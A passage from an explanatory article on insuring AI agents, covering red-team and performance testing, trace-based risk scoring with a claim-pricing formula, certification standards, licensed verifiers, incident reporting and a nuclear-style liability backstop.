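Trout and colleagues want insurers to test agents directly instead of waiting for claims data. The tests would include performance evaluations, which measure how often an agent fails at realistic tasks, and red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make it fail. Munich Re already sells a policy of this general type. It agrees on an error rate with the client and pays if the system exceeds that rate.

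Tests can price common errors, but for the $50 million failure an insurer would need the same 7.5 million clean trials as the manufacturer.

Red teaming may be more useful for rare disasters, because it can show how large a loss could get and which safeguard would limit it. Suppose testers find that very large losses can only happen through payments to new accounts, and the insurer requires the bank to block any such payment above $10,000. Even if the agent failed once in 50,000 invoices and lost the full $10,000 each time, the expected loss would be 20 cents per invoice. The cap would make the risk insurable even though the insurer had learned little about the failure rate.

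Trout and colleagues also want developers to give insurers data on how much clients use their agents and what the agents do, much as some drivers let car insurers record their driving. If premiums reflected this data, light users would no longer subsidise heavy ones, and a firm would pay more for each extra invoice it delegated. Clients might object to an insurer and a developer sharing detailed information about their business.

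*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* develops this idea using traces, the logs of what an agent does. Its method gives each action a score that depends on how far the damage could spread, how uncertain the action is, when it happens, and how clearly someone could attribute a loss to it. It multiplies the result by a measure of irreversibility, so merely reading a file scores zero. It then converts the scores into a probability p that the client will make a claim, and calculates the expected claim as

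p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here v measures how well the evidence ties the loss to the agent, ρ is the share the client keeps, S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible and C is the limit. Suppose a $50 million failure occurs once in five million invoices, the evidence is perfect, the client keeps no further share, the deductible is $1 million and the limit is $10 million. The insurer would pay $10 million for each failure, or $2 per invoice on average.

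In a simulated portfolio, charging every client of a product the same premium produced prices that differed from the expected claim by an average of $17,700 per task. The paper's pricing method reduced this error to $569. Under the uniform premium, clients with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000, while some financial firms underpaid by as much as $55,000.

These numbers mainly show that the method is consistent with its own assumptions, because the researchers also wrote the rules that determined the losses. Experts accepted 295 of 300 resulting loss estimates unchanged, which makes the rules plausible but is not a substitute for data from real claims. On 5,000 real traces from programming agents, the risk score ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

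The researchers also used the scores to decide when a person should review an action or the agent should work in an isolated environment. On 1,000 real programming traces, this reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The losses were again estimates, and the worst 5% is only 50 traces, far too few to assess the risk of a failure that occurs once in a million tasks.

They limit their claims to narrowly defined agents. By their formula, if the largest possible loss doubles and nothing else changes, an insurer needs 16 times as many traces to be sure that this kind of pricing works better. An insurer would therefore learn to price an invoice agent whose losses are capped much sooner than one with full access to the company's accounts.

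### Standards and the people who sell them

An insurer cannot test every client from scratch, so it may rely on a certificate. In 1894, for example, insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment, and its mark became a common condition for insurance. After the electrical code adopted a safety switch that the laboratory had helped to standardise, US home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Newer wiring and appliances may explain part of the fall.

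Current AI standards vary in how much they require. Trout and colleagues compare how they deal with AI systems inventing facts. The international standard ISO 42001 does not mention the problem, and the American government's voluntary framework recommends safeguards. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires specific safeguards and outside tests every quarter.

The insurer AIUC wrote the AIUC-1 standard and insures only clients certified under it. Four of the report's 37 authors list AIUC as their affiliation. The report discloses this conflict of interest and describes the standard's drawbacks, including the burden on clients. The other authors include Weil and employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, of brokers such as Aon, and of Anthropic and OpenAI. Many of these people would gain from a larger market for AI insurance, which is a reason for caution about the report's forecast that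 businesses will be able to buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030.

CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to verify AI systems. The non-profit Fathom developed this idea and sponsored the CSIS study. Connecticut will let up to five such organisations operate in a voluntary trial from July 2027. A bill in Ohio would go further and presume that a company is not liable for harms in the category that a licensed organisation has verified. The injured person could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company committed intentional misconduct or deceived the verifier.

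The Ohio approach would give insurers better information, but it would make firms pay for fewer of their agents' errors. A manufacturer that had been honest with the verifier would probably owe nothing for a failure, so, as under a negligence rule, it would have no reason to limit how much it delegates. The public would then depend on the verifier to set the right limit.

### Shared records and public backstops

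Insurers, like the firms they cover, would learn faster if they pooled their records. American antitrust law allows them to share claims data, but each insurer hopes to profit from information its rivals lack. Major cyber insurers began sharing data only in 2021, more than 20 years after the first cyber policies.

Like Trout and colleagues, CSIS supports a mix of compulsory and voluntary incident reports. Schwarcz and Wolff also want compulsory reports, so the industry and its critics agree on this remedy. Illinois already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Incident reports would help least with the largest losses, which may be too rare to price even from a complete record.

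For those losses, both CSIS and Trout and colleagues look to the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry pays about the next $13 billion, and the government backs both. Under a similar arrangement for AI, insurers would pay $500 million of the $5 billion loss from the shared failure, and the AI industry would pay the other $4.5 billion. If five developers split that equally, each would owe $900 million, which would give them a strong reason to care how safe each other's models were.

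With such a limit, the insurer in the example would need about $500 million in capital instead of $5 billion, and the premium would fall from about $650,000 to $155,000, less than the $200,000 that each firm gains. But somebody would still have to bear the other $4.5 billion, an average of $45,000 per firm per year. Firms would lose their whole gain if they paid for this too, and if taxpayers covered it for nothing, the subsidy would be the reason firms delegated.

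An AI backstop would also be harder to run than a nuclear one. A faulty model could cause small losses at thousands of firms before anyone connected them, whereas reactors are in known places and their accidents are easier to identify. CSIS therefore wants the law to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe and who decides. It cites the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017. The insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, and the dispute lasted until January 2024.
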